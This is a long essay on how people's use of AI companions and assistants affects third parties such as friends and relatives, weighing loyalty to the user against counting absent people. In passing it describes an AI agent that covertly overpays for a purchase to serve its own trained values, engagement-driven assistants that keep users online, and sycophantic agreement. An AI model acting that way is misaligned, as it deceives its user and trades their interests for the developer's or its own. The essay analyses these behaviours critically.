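# What other people lose when AI company and help satisfy the user

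## How a satisfied user's AI habits can affect other people

People now turn to AI systems such as ChatGPT for conversation, comfort and answers to everyday questions, some of which they used to get from friends, relatives and colleagues. Researchers have mostly studied how this affects the user, but it can also affect third parties, the people who take no part in the exchange with the AI.

Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, spent Thursday evenings together for years. Ann now spends them talking to an AI. She enjoys it and would say she is content, but nobody has asked Ben how the change affected him.

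The AI did not lie to Ann or talk her out of seeing her friends, and Ann broke no promise. Friends also drift apart over a new job, a baby or a long television series, and the one left behind rarely has a claim against anybody. But in this case a company built a product that works as intended and that Ann is glad to have, and Ben may still be worse off.

### Terms for what Ben loses

An externality is a harm or benefit that one person's choice causes for others and that the chooser does not take into account. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Ben's empty Thursday looks similar, since Ann made the choice and Ben bears part of the loss. But if Ann gave his disappointment its full weight and still preferred to stay in, she did not ignore that loss. Ben might also benefit from her choice. If Ann used to spend her Thursdays complaining about her manager,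 he may be relieved that she now complains to an AI instead. To settle whether lost company meets the economist's definition, we have to add up what each of them gains and loses.

An internality is a harm that a person's choice does to their own later self and that they overlook when choosing. Suppose that two years from now Ann's father dies and she finds that she has nobody to ring at midnight. That would be serious, and perhaps a reason to build the AI differently, but the complaint would be Ann's. It is easy to confuse with Ben's complaint because the same habit can produce both. Even if Ann never regrets her choice, Ben still has less company on Thursdays.

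A network effect exists when the value of an activity to one person depends on how many others take part. If only Ann spends her evenings with an AI, Ben can ring somebody else. If most of the people he knows spend theirs that way, going out is worth less to him, and he may start using an AI too without much wanting to. Economists call this effect a network externality when people ignore it in their choices. Social media offer a real example. Deseret News (2026), summarising that year's World Happiness Report, described a sample of US college students, most of whom wished the platforms did not exist, who used them because other people did. The parallel with Ann is loose, because her AI doesn't become better company for her when Ben has one too. Any pressure on Ben would come from having fewer people to go out with.

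Friendship is also what economists call a relational good, something that exists only when particular people produce and enjoy it together. Ann has found a substitute for her evening with Ben. An AI could give Ben conversation too, but it could not replace Ann's company, which is what he has lost. In this respect the case differs from that of the factory, whose owner could at least pay for the laundry.

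The last term is social capital, the stock of ties, trust and shared norms that people build by spending time together and can later draw on. Ben keeps Ann's spare key, and Ann would drive him to hospital. Their dinners maintained these arrangements, though neither of them came for that reason. Missing one Thursday dinner hardly reduces the stock, so the loss is easy to overlook while it is happening.

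### Two routes to the same loss

Ann's Thursdays are an example of AI companionship replacing a person. The effect on Ben is the same whether Ann uses a companion AI or a general-purpose assistant. People use companion AIs, such as Replika and Character.AI, for a continuing personal relationship, while most people use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, for practical tasks.

Practical help can have a similar effect even when the user isn't looking for company. Ann used to ring her mother for a recipe, and they would talk for half an hour about the neighbours and her mother's knee. Now she gets the recipe from the assistant in seconds. At work she used to go to a colleague's desk when she needed an idea, and now she asks the assistant for that too. Ann doesn't think she has replaced either of them, but she has one less reason to talk to them.

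Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, describe two ways in which such practical use could reduce contact between people. Users may ask the AI for help instead of asking another person. They may also give it a task, such as a piece of work or a search for information, that would have brought them into contact with others. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that AI saves people time which they then spend with one another. Displacement, meaning AI use that takes the place of contact with people, therefore needs to be measured case by case. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure it by paying ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks.

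The two routes differ in how clearly the person who loses out can see the loss. Ben knows he has lost his Thursdays, so he can complain, sulk, or invite Ann to something better. Ann's mother knows only that the phone rings less often. She can't point to a particular call that Ann didn't make, and Ann doesn't realize she skipped one, because she only wanted to know how long to cook the lamb. Friends and families usually correct each other's neglect through complaint and apology, which work much less well when neither side can see the neglect.

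### Three levels of harm

Researchers who study AI companions commonly sort the possible harms by how far they reach. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a division from earlier work into individual, dyadic and social harm. Individual harm affects the user's state of mind and capacity for relationships. Dyadic harm is a decline in trust, intimacy or satisfaction in one particular relationship. Social harm includes shrinking networks, falling participation and isolation. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a team including researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI made much the same division into harm to users, to their relationships with other humans, and to society.

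In the running case, the individual level concerns Ann alone, and by assumption nothing is wrong there. The dyadic level is her friendship with Ben. For the social level, imagine that Ann and Ben also belonged to a pub quiz team of five. Harm to a group need not be proportional to the number of people who leave it. The team can survive without Ann, but if a second member drops out it may fold, and the remaining three then lose their evening because of choices made by two people, one of whom they may barely know.

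Ben fits this scheme awkwardly. Nguyen and colleagues define the individual level to cover only the user, so Ben's loneliness has to count as harm to the relationship. But a friendship can cool without hurting him much, if he was tiring of it too, and he can be hurt while Ann believes the friendship is as good as ever. The scheme reflects the material researchers have to work with. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of harm in conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and somebody like Ben appears in such a transcript only if the user mentions him.

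### How many people use AI for company or help

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Little of what they write is about friendship or love. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million.

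Other counts are in the same range. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and found that relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of their conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the total. Anthropic counted only people asking what they themselves should do, which excluded anyone who just wanted to chat about a bad day.

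Such figures may understate the companionship route. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found from chat logs that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than transactional ones, so counting conversations gives them less weight than counting messages would. Topic is also an imperfect guide to a conversation's purpose, since someone may talk about football for company. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted the turns in its participants' conversations by the role they gave the system instead of by subject, and classed 14.2% of turns as companionship, rising to 35.2% when people spoke aloud. Habits are also changing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and December 2025, though the "personal" use it describes includes many requests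 for things like recipes.

The 1.9% figure is the wrong one for the practical route. Ann's question about the lamb would fall under practical guidance or information, which together make up more than half of all ChatGPT use. Most such questions don't take the place of asking a person, because the user would otherwise have used a search engine or not bothered. But some unknown fraction would have gone to a mother or a colleague. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whom people would have asked instead.

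Surveys count people, whereas logs count messages, and survey results vary enormously with the wording. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a poll in May 2026, classed 27% of American adults online as AI companion users. People qualified if they had used AI in any one of seven ways in the previous six months. The first was to amuse or entertain themselves, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adults online. This is close to the 4% of US adults who use chatbots for companionship in the surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, where 10% used them for emotional support or advice. For American teenagers, the same surveys give 16% for casual conversation and 12% for support. Davidson quotes a 2025 report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once,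 which is very different from relying on one for company.

Elon University also asked its companion users whether they would generally rather talk with AI or with friends and family. In response, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. But Ben may lose time with Ann anyway, because she can prefer his company in general and still choose the AI when she is tired, it is raining, and he lives across town.

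The broadest recent survey is by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, who published it on 17 November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% of the young people surveyed "had an AI companion" and that around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. The phrase "had an AI companion" probably overstates the finding. The same article also describes the 33% as having used AI as a companion, and *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the survey, describes them as having used AI for friendly conversation. Such use does not necessarily amount to a continuing relationship. More of the young people had used AI to look up information (82%) or get advice (68%), which again suggests that AI habits affect other people more through practical help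 than through company.

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes a sample of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In two countries, the researchers interviewed a random sample face to face. In the other 14, they used non-random online samples, so the results may not apply to young people in general. The median share of respondents with a close in-person friend was 93% across countries.

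Together, the two headline numbers suggest that most young people who use AI for company also have a friend, like Ben, who could notice their absence. If 93% have a close friend, about 7% do not, and even if all of that 7% used AI for company, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who do. This estimate is rough because a median across countries can't be combined exactly with another figure. The numbers also don't show whether the friends see any less of them. Gallup's researchers said that their data cannot establish whether AI companionship "supplements or substitutes for human relationships". Their respondents, like those in every other count here, were in Ann's position, and nobody surveyed the friends.

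The questions are whether Ben's loss is a cost in the economist's sense, how large such losses are across everyone in his position, and whether an assistant built to serve Ann should take him into account. One view is that the assistant owes loyalty only to Ann, and that she and Ben should work out what she owes him. Another is that Ben's interests should affect how the assistant behaves, even though he is not its user and Ann has no complaint. A third is that there is little real conflict, because an assistant that serves Ann well across her whole life, and not just on Thursday evening, will already protect most of what Ben could lose.

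## The view that an assistant owes its loyalty to the user alone

On this view, Ann's assistant should treat Ben much as her solicitor would, giving his interests the same weight Ann does. It can discuss him whenever she brings him up, and it should help her be a better friend if she wants to be. But if she wants to stay in on Thursday, it shouldn't treat his disappointment as a reason against her plan.

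This view combines a claim about Ann, that she is free to spend Thursday without Ben, with a claim about the assistant, that it should take up her purposes instead of weighing them against other people's. Someone might accept the first claim but reject the second because they think a product with a billion users should be designed with some regard for the people around those users.

### Ann's freedom to stop seeing Ben

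Few people think one adult owes another their company, and freedom of association would mean little if nobody could leave. In *Should there be Freedom of Dissociation?*, Oderberg calls freedom of dissociation a corollary of freedom of association. He is concerned with people whose work goes against their conscience, but the inference applies more widely. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), where he claimed "a right to choose the society most acceptable to us".

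Mill anticipated the objection that almost everything a person does affects someone else. He admitted this and made duty the test instead of harm. Conduct becomes other people's business when it violates a "distinct and assignable obligation", a particular duty to a particular person. His example is a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his family. The man deserves blame for failing his family and creditors, but not for the extravagance. He would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment. By the same reasoning, what Ann owes Ben doesn't depend on whether she spent his Thursday with an AI, at a choir or on her tax return.

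If someone breaks no specific duty and perceptibly hurts nobody in particular, Mill calls the injury "constructive" and thinks society can bear it for the sake of freedom. That would cover a street that grows slightly less friendly, but not the loss to Ben, a particular man who minds it. To answer his case, a defender of the loyalty view needs Mill's next chapter, on losses that give nobody a claim. Mill says there that whoever succeeds in a competitive examination benefits from the others' disappointment, and that society gives the losers no right against this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Ben has lost out in a similar way, much as a shop loses a customer, because Ann preferred something else.

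### A friend, a spouse, a child and a bowling club

But Mill also held that a person who encourages someone to rely on them, by a promise or by conduct, takes on new obligations. Other considerations may outweigh those obligations, but the person can't ignore them. Spending Thursdays with Ben for years is conduct of that kind. If Ben turned down a place in a choir because it met on Thursdays, Ann owes him fair warning before she stops meeting him, and probably an explanation, but she doesn't owe him another ten years of meetings.

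A spouse has usually relied on much more. Suppose a husband spends every evening with a companion AI. Mill thought a spouse's reliance should make a great difference to the moral freedom to end a marriage, though little to the legal freedom. But he didn't think anyone had to keep the contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". He also thought people deserve reproach for habits that are harmless in themselves but painful to those who share their lives and depend on them for comfort. So the husband may be free to leave, but while he stays, how he spends his evenings is also his spouse's concern.

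The obligation is clear with small children. A father who chats to an AI while his toddler sits unattended is failing someone who can't release him from his duty or find another father. He would be equally at fault if he were reading a book.

The bowling club has a much weaker claim. Ann owes it what she has agreed to do, such as playing on Saturday or keeping the accounts if she is the treasurer. She may leave when the season ends, even if the club then folds for lack of players. The other members may together lose more than Ben does, but on Mill's test they still have no complaint against her, because the size of a loss doesn't create a duty. Defenders of the loyalty view will count this as a merit, because otherwise the more people enjoyed your company, the less free you would be to withdraw it.

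Mill gives less support to the claim about the assistant. His test settles when society may condemn or punish people, and he accepted that others could offer them advice, or even force it on them, as long as they made the final decision. If the assistant points out that a cancellation at six o'clock might hurt Ben, and then drafts the message anyway, it has taken away none of Ann's liberty. Mill gives a reason not to coerce or blame her, but no reason for the assistant to keep quiet about Ben.

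### Hobbies, house moves and weddings

A second argument appeals to consistency. If Ann takes up the cello, gets married or moves to Lisbon, Ben loses his Thursdays just as surely. Her cello teacher doesn't ask who will miss her, and a letting agent who brought up Ben's loneliness while showing her a flat would seem impertinent. Even making friends has this effect. Brownlee (2014) observes in *Freedom of Association* that close ties take time and commitment, so choosing them with some people means not having them with others. An assistant that helped Ann look for flats in Lisbon without objection, but counted Ben's loss when she wanted an evening with an AI, would hold AI to a standard that nobody applies to anything else. If it counted his loss every time, its nagging would be unbearable.

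One reply is that time spent with a husband or an orchestra benefits them too, so somebody gains when Ben loses, whereas the AI presumably gets nothing out of Ann's evening. But nobody else gains when she gardens or reads a long novel either, and nobody holds booksellers responsible for the friends their customers neglect. The reply therefore doesn't justify treating one person's evenings with an AI differently from her other solitary evenings.

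A better reply is that some advisers do take absent people into account. The cello teacher and the letting agent have narrow jobs, but if Ann asked a sensible aunt whether to move to Lisbon, the aunt would probably ask about her mother's knee, and Ann might think less of her if she didn't. People ask a general-purpose assistant to find flats, and they also ask it whether to move. The consistency argument therefore shows that time with an AI deserves no more suspicion than time with a cello, but it leaves open how much Ben should count when Ann asks for advice about her life.

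### Professionals who serve one client

A lawyer who negotiates a divorce for the wife doesn't soften the terms because the husband is upset. A doctor treats a rich old man without considering his heirs' interest in the inheritance. People confide in lawyers and doctors partly because they know whose side these professionals are on, and Ann might not admit to an assistant that she finds Ben tiring if she thought it might take his side.

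Legal scholars have applied this model to AI. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the US law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, the principal. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, and may not exploit gaps in the instructions to favour a third party without the principal's consent. Almost all of Ann's requests contain such gaps. "Find me something nice to do on Thursday" could well mean dinner with Ben, but an assistant that suggested it for Ben's sake would be exploiting the gap to favour him.

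In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two sellers of the same model and picks the more expensive one because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. The user gets the phonograph within budget but has unknowingly paid for somebody else's values. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where this would break the law. If the assistant steered Ann towards Ben because he was lonely, and didn't tell her why, it would likewise be using her evening for a purpose she hadn't agreed to.

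Critics can answer that a lawyer may be one-sided because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge decides between them. Nobody represents Ben, which weakens the comparison with litigation, but doctors have no opposing doctor and we still expect them to serve the patient. Whether a therapist owes anything to a client's family is a harder question. Riedl and Desai also point out that agency law protects third parties. A seller can sue an agent who exceeds their authority or conceals that they are acting for someone else. But those rules protect people who do business with the agent, and Ben hasn't. They would be relevant to him mainly if the assistant wrote to him for Ann, and then they would support requiring it to be honest, so it shouldn't invent a migraine for her.

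The more serious difficulty is defining loyalty to Ann. For someone buying a phonograph, it means getting the lower price, but there is no similar measure for how Ann spends a Thursday evening. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee has, and suggests that an AI with such a duty could consider the user's health and well-being more broadly. A good lawyer does something similar when she warns a client that she will regret suing her brother. But then a loyal assistant has to consider Ben again, as part of what is good for Ann, and needs some opinion about how good he is for her.

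Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, limits how far a company may act on such opinions. He places the fiduciary duties, including good faith, on the developer. Suppose a developer makes an existing assistant push back more often because the developer believes this is better for users. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose business. Lange thinks the developer has still overstepped, even if it is right about what is good for users, because they never authorised it to impose that view. He compares it to a trustee who invests competently but chooses the investments according to her ideology. By this reasoning, a company shouldn't change the assistant Ann already uses so that it sends her back to Ben. However, Lange gives developers wide latitude in the initial design, so a company could offer an assistant that took an interest in her friends from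 the start. He also accepts later changes that the law requires to protect third parties.

The professional model therefore supports much of the loyalty view. It rules out covertly serving Ben at Ann's expense, but it allows the assistant to tell Ann something about Ben that she would want to know.

### Helping someone leave an abusive partner

Suppose Clara asks an assistant how to leave a partner who reads her messages and controls her money. He will lose her company, and he may mind far more than Ben minds about Thursdays. An assistant that weighs everybody's losses has to give his some weight, while one that is loyal to Clara alone can simply help her.

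The natural reply is that any reasonable weighing would favour Clara. Brownlee goes further in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, treating extremely brutal, hostile or degrading company as a form of social deprivation. If Brownlee is right, Clara's social needs are themselves a reason for her to leave. This reply would be enough if the assistant knew all the facts.

But Clara may not describe her situation as abuse. She may write that her husband gets upset when she goes out and would fall apart without her. Someone with a sad but harmless husband might write the same thing. If the assistant gives weight to absent people by default, it may ask her to think of his feelings, and she would have to prove her case before getting help.

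An assistant's advice can matter a great deal to someone in her position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Freedom of Association*, which Brownlee co-wrote, gives four conditions from the political theorist William Galston for being free to leave. A person must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be psychologically free to act on that assessment, and be capable of taking up another way of life. The entry sets these conditions against the view that a wife who is tormented, destitute and terrified of the outside world is still free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains her. An assistant can help her meet several of the conditions, for instance by finding a refuge or working out whether she could afford the rent. If it dwells on her partner's loneliness, she will find it harder to act on her own judgement.

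A loyal assistant will also make mistakes. Some users will describe a decent friend as a monster, and the assistant will help to cut him off. But the friend can usually call and argue, whereas Clara may not get a second chance. That difference justifies a loyal default when a user is trying to get away from somebody. It has little bearing on Ann's case, because she isn't trying to escape from Ben and merely finds it easier to stay at home. It also doesn't cancel duties to children. According to the encyclopedia entry, divorcing spouses keep some duties even to each other, especially when one of them is looking after the children.

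### Brownlee's right against social deprivation

Brownlee rejects the starting point of the loyalty view. She calls Mill's claim that we may choose the society most acceptable to us "patently false". Her argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "free to leave". If Ann has a moral permission to refuse someone's company, she does nothing wrong by refusing. If she has a claim-right to refuse, other people mustn't force her to accept it, even when refusing is wrong. Brownlee thinks we have a strong claim-right to refuse company, which only very serious needs can override, but no general moral permission to refuse it.

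Her reason is that people need one another. She cites research that links chronic loneliness to depression, high blood pressure and earlier death in older adults. She argues that everyone has a human right against social deprivation, by which she means a persistent lack of access to minimally supportive contact with other people. Being alone doesn't in itself violate this right, since some people, such as nuns and astronauts, may choose it. Children and severely incapacitated adults have a right to actual companions, while everyone else has a right to adequate opportunities to form ties.

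Everyone has a corresponding duty to care whether isolated people get the contact they need, and to contribute some company of their own where necessary. The duty to include a particular person falls on those with a special responsibility for them, such as parents, and passes to others who are well placed to help if those people fail. Public institutions can help, but Brownlee doubts that paid staff can reliably supply lasting personal ties. Nobody has a duty to keep company with every lonely person, or with any given one. We owe nothing to someone who has other company available and simply prefers ours.

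This last point defeats Ben's claim, as long as he has a sister and a few other friends. But if he were 84 and housebound, and Ann were his only visitor, then on Brownlee's account she might have a duty to keep visiting, at least until somebody else could. This duty may arise even without a long friendship. In one of Brownlee's examples, a small boy with busy parents keeps following a grumpy retired neighbour around. The neighbour acquires some duty to put up with him, because the boy is vulnerable and his company isn't much of a burden.

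Ann's duty could therefore change without her doing anything. If Ben's other friends gradually stop coming, perhaps because they too have found something easier to do in the evenings, she may become the only one left. She might not notice, and an assistant that knew only her side would have no way to tell.

In *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, Couto asks what social rights protect, and distinguishes basic social interaction from something deeper. If basic interaction is enough, chats with a postman might partly meet Ben's claim. If the right is to opportunities for meaningful relationships, as Couto's title suggests, Ben can ask for more, but still not for Ann in particular. Technology might also meet part of the need. The encyclopedia entry mentions Japanese care homes that use robots to comfort lonely residents, and leaves open whether this fulfils a duty or just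 changes what people mean by care.

Brownlee's reply refutes the claim that no adult ever owes company to another. But it doesn't show that most people in Ben's position are owed company by a particular friend, and when there is a duty, it is Ann's. The assistant has a smaller responsibility. If Ann has mentioned that nobody else visits Ben, the assistant should take that seriously when she asks whether it matters if she stops visiting.

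### When the adviser profits from the advice

Ann's freedom to stay in doesn't automatically give a company the freedom to encourage her to. Mill's general rule was "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do," but he thought it became doubtful when the adviser profits from the advice. In his example, people must be free to gamble, but it is less clear that the keeper of a gambling house should be free to make a living by urging them on. Mill saw considerable force in the case for restricting such businesses but declined to decide whether it justified punishing the owner and not the gambler. He was firmer about alcohol, holding that the sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was "a real evil" that justified special restrictions.

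Mill's worry about advice from people who stand to gain from it applies here too. He was writing about conduct that society considers bad for the person who engages in it, whereas an evening with an AI needn't be bad for Ann. But if a company earns more the longer she stays online, it has a financial interest in whether she spends Thursdays with Ben, and she can't easily tell whether that interest has affected what the assistant tells her about him.

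Under Lange's duty of loyalty, a company can train an assistant on signals that track whether users benefit without a conflict of interest. User satisfaction is an imperfect measure of benefit, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. But a company that optimises for engagement to retain users or make money from them does have a conflict of interest, which Lange considers a breach of its duty even if no user is harmed. On his account, the company must remove the conflict, stop it from affecting the assistant, or give up the activity. Sycophancy, the habit of affirming users whether or not they are right, needs separate attention because training on human ratings can produce it under any business model. If Ann complains that Ben is selfish and the assistant agrees because people tend to rate agreement highly, Ben may lose a friend even though nobody set out to profit from it.

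So a company can't defend an assistant that talks Ann out of seeing people by appealing to her freedom. This reply succeeds, but a defender of the loyalty view can accept it, since pushing Ann to stay online for the company's sake is disloyal to her. A ban on such pressure benefits Ben only incidentally, and it doesn't help him if the company is scrupulous and Ann, well informed and under no pressure, still prefers the AI.

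A presumption in Ann's favour survives. When she decides not to see another adult who has no special claim on her, the assistant shouldn't weigh his wish for her company against her choice, or secretly work for him. It may still tell her things about him that bear on her decision. The presumption no longer holds when she has a duty to the person who loses out, and advocates of loyal AI differ over which duties count. Riedl and Desai make an exception only for breaking the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a proposal that AI should serve users' best interests "while avoiding wrongdoing", a phrase that could cover much more. Anyone who defends Ann's freedom with Mill's test should accept the broader exception, because the obligations Mill had in mind, such as those to a spouse, go well beyond what a court would enforce. The father with the toddler may not be breaking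 any law by chatting for another hour, but an assistant that knows the child is waiting has good reason to mention it.

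## The view that absent people should count

A loyal assistant considers Ben only when Ann cares about him or owes him something. People who reject this limit think his loss counts in its own right. If Ann gains a mildly pleasant evening and Ben loses the one conversation he looks forward to all week, they would consider that a bad result even though Ann broke no duty. They would also want the company behind the assistant to care about it. They don't have to blame Ann, because their claim is about what a good assistant would do.

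### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of AI alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

One of their examples is Mark, who builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people using it. It works, but it also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed by this, the system has failed him because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The same distinction applies to Ann. If she would be upset to learn how rarely she now rings her mother, an assistant that served her better would help them both, but if she wouldn't mind, it would not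 help her mother.

The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated by whoever benefits. Ben fits that description whether or not Ann ignored his loss. Korinek and Balwit don't want to eliminate every externality. An AI that puts some people out of work may still be worth having, provided that somebody has taken those losses into account.

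Economists do this kind of counting with a social welfare function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is for society. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's welfare, weighted equally. Suppose that staying in on Thursday makes Ann better off by 2 units and Ben worse off by 5. The total falls by 3, so it is better for society if she goes out. The Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off person. If that is Ben, even a small loss to him outweighs a large gain to Ann, so an assistant built on either rule would favor her going out.

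Korinek and Balwit treat such functions as a benchmark and don't propose installing one. Imposing a bad one would do harm, even with good intentions. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved in 1950 that, under some modest conditions, no method of combining people's preferences always gives society a complete and consistent ranking, unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore adopt a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which people broadly agree. Where people disagree, they may still agree to leave one another free.

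That concession greatly weakens Ben's claim. People broadly agree that a father shouldn't leave his toddler unattended, but they don't agree that Ann should spend Thursday with Ben, and most would probably say it is up to her. In Korinek and Balwit's own example, two competing companies' AIs may take customers from each other, which is a large negative externality, yet both systems can be socially aligned because society permits competition. A defender of the loyalty view could say that society permits people to change friends too. Smaller groups may agree on more, and Korinek and Balwit apply their idea to clubs and communities as well as to countries. A quiz team of five could easily agree that members give a week's notice before dropping out, but a general-purpose assistant will rarely know a quiz team's rules.

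Better engineering can't settle these conflicts because they are between people, so Korinek and Balwit rely largely on governance. They suggest impact assessments, like those governments require before building a motorway, and then social norms, laws and taxes. They also want some norms to apply directly to AI systems, because new capabilities can make old rules inadequate. Mass surveillance once took so much labour that a law against it would have been redundant, but AI has made it far less laborious. Perhaps something similar is true of company. Ben never had to compete with somebody who was free to talk to Ann at any hour, so friends never needed a custom for this.

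### Adding the developer and society

Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, also look beyond the user and the assistant. They include the developer and society, which covers people who never use the product. They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", and they count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. Favouring the user over society would cover cases where Ann gains and Ben loses. Favouring the developer over society would cover a company that keeps Ann online for the revenue. An assistant can also favour society over the user, for instance by unduly limiting Ann's freedom for a collective goal, so on this account it can be too concerned about Ben.

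This view then depends on what "disproportionately" means, and Gabriel and colleagues offer no formula. They doubt that we know how to balance one person's benefit against another's harm. They also doubt that balancing is always right, because people have rights. For example, an assistant shouldn't tell Ann something Ben said in confidence merely because she would gain more than he would lose. They accept some partiality towards the user, since that is part of what makes an assistant personal. They look to principles that people have reached through a fair public process to decide how much partiality is acceptable.

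They expect developers to neglect non-users especially where the harm is diffuse, as it is when thousands of people each lose a little company. Most of their examples involve more aggressive uses, though, such as using an assistant to outcompete people who don't have one for jobs or public services. They also consider Mill's limits on liberty, but Ben has no right to Ann's time on Thursdays, so he would have to rely on their broader worry about externalities.

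Later work has developed some parts of this four-way relation more than others. Lange observes that most accounts of alignment still begin with the user and the AI. He adds the developer, to work out what the developer owes the user, but leaves out Ben. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, includes him by counting the people a system affects among those whose interests matter. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed in the process. A system could perform almost perfectly, hide nothing and still be misaligned because it served one group to the detriment of another.

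LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system have the least access to ways of correcting it. Ann's mother is in a much milder version of that position. She has no account with the company, never sees a transcript and wouldn't know what to complain about. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected people can contest how a system works, which is different from asking the system to be considerate. *Philanthropy and the All Affected Principle* makes a similar distinction about rich donors, between considering people's interests and giving them a say. The principle is that people should have influence over exercises of power that affect them, and the paper argues that the reasons for it apply to private power as well as to governments. An assistant might consider Ben's interests, but only a company or a public body could give people like him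 a say.

### A therapist's duty to people outside the room

Family therapists faced this problem long before people confided in chatbots. Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy (1920–2007), a Hungarian American psychiatrist, founded contextual therapy, which treats fairness between relatives as a condition of their health. He called the therapist's proper stance multidirected partiality. Benjamin and Benjamin, in *Application of Contextual Therapy to the Treatment of Multiple Personality Disorder*, explain that this stance makes the therapist accountable to everyone the treatment may affect, including relatives who never attend. The therapist tries to empathise with each of them and acknowledge the injustices they have suffered.

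Benjamin and Benjamin insist that this isn't neutrality, but the two are easy to confuse. *Integrative systemic and family therapy for social anxiety disorder*, a treatment manual, uses the terms interchangeably and recommends giving everyone similar speaking time. An absent person gets no speaking time, so only the original version could help Ben.

Ducommun-Nagy (2026), in *Mental illness*, describes a mother with a delusional disorder who disconnected the phone because she believed people were ringing to taunt her. Her daughter Lea, aged 15, was in hospital with severe depression, and the mother worried that cutting Lea off from her friends had made it worse. The therapist saw the mother alone and first acknowledged how unfair the taunting was, whether or not the callers existed. The therapist then asked about voicemail. The mother liked the idea, because her tormentors wouldn't dare to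 leave messages and Lea could ring her friends back. The therapist had protected Lea's interests in her absence without siding against her mother. Lea was already a patient, which Ben is not, but an assistant could look for a similar arrangement. If Ann is always exhausted on Thursdays, it might suggest lunch on Saturday.

In *Keeping or Ending Commitments*, Doherty describes therapy that leaves absent people out of account. As a young therapist he saw Mary Ann, who had two small children and an unhappy marriage, and he helped her list what she personally would gain and lose by leaving. When she worried about the children, he told her they would be fine if she was happy with her decision. He now thinks he treated her marriage like a job she might swap for another, and that her husband and children "deserved better". In his view, therapists who ask only what the client stands to gain favour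 self-interest while believing they are neutral. He also repeats stories from people he knows about therapists who urged divorce on clients who had said they didn't want one, though he can't vouch for the details. Still, anyone who hears only one side of a marriage every week can easily come to share it, and an AI assistant hears only the user's side of any situation.

In *Are Trustworthiness and Fairness Enough*, Fowers and Wenger (1997) criticize contextual therapy, arguing that Boszormenyi-Nagy offers an ethical vision of the family while denying that he has one. They think his therapy may be unable to deal with relatives who hold different but legitimate ideals of family life, because he defines fairness subjectively. They also object that he relies on self-interest as the main motive for treating people well. Contextual therapists teach that people gain self-worth and inner freedom by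 giving. Fowers and Wenger understandably call this self-defeating. If Ann visits Ben because visiting is good for her, she has no reason to go on an evening when visiting would not be good for her.

In *Response to "Are Trustworthiness and Fairness Enough?"*, Boszormenyi-Nagy (1997) answered that his critics had misunderstood him. He said that he had never claimed to restore justice among family members, which would be too grandiose an aim for any therapy, and that they had missed his main principle, the balance of giving and receiving. His reply makes the therapy more modest, but a therapist still has to respond when two relatives disagree about where the balance lies.

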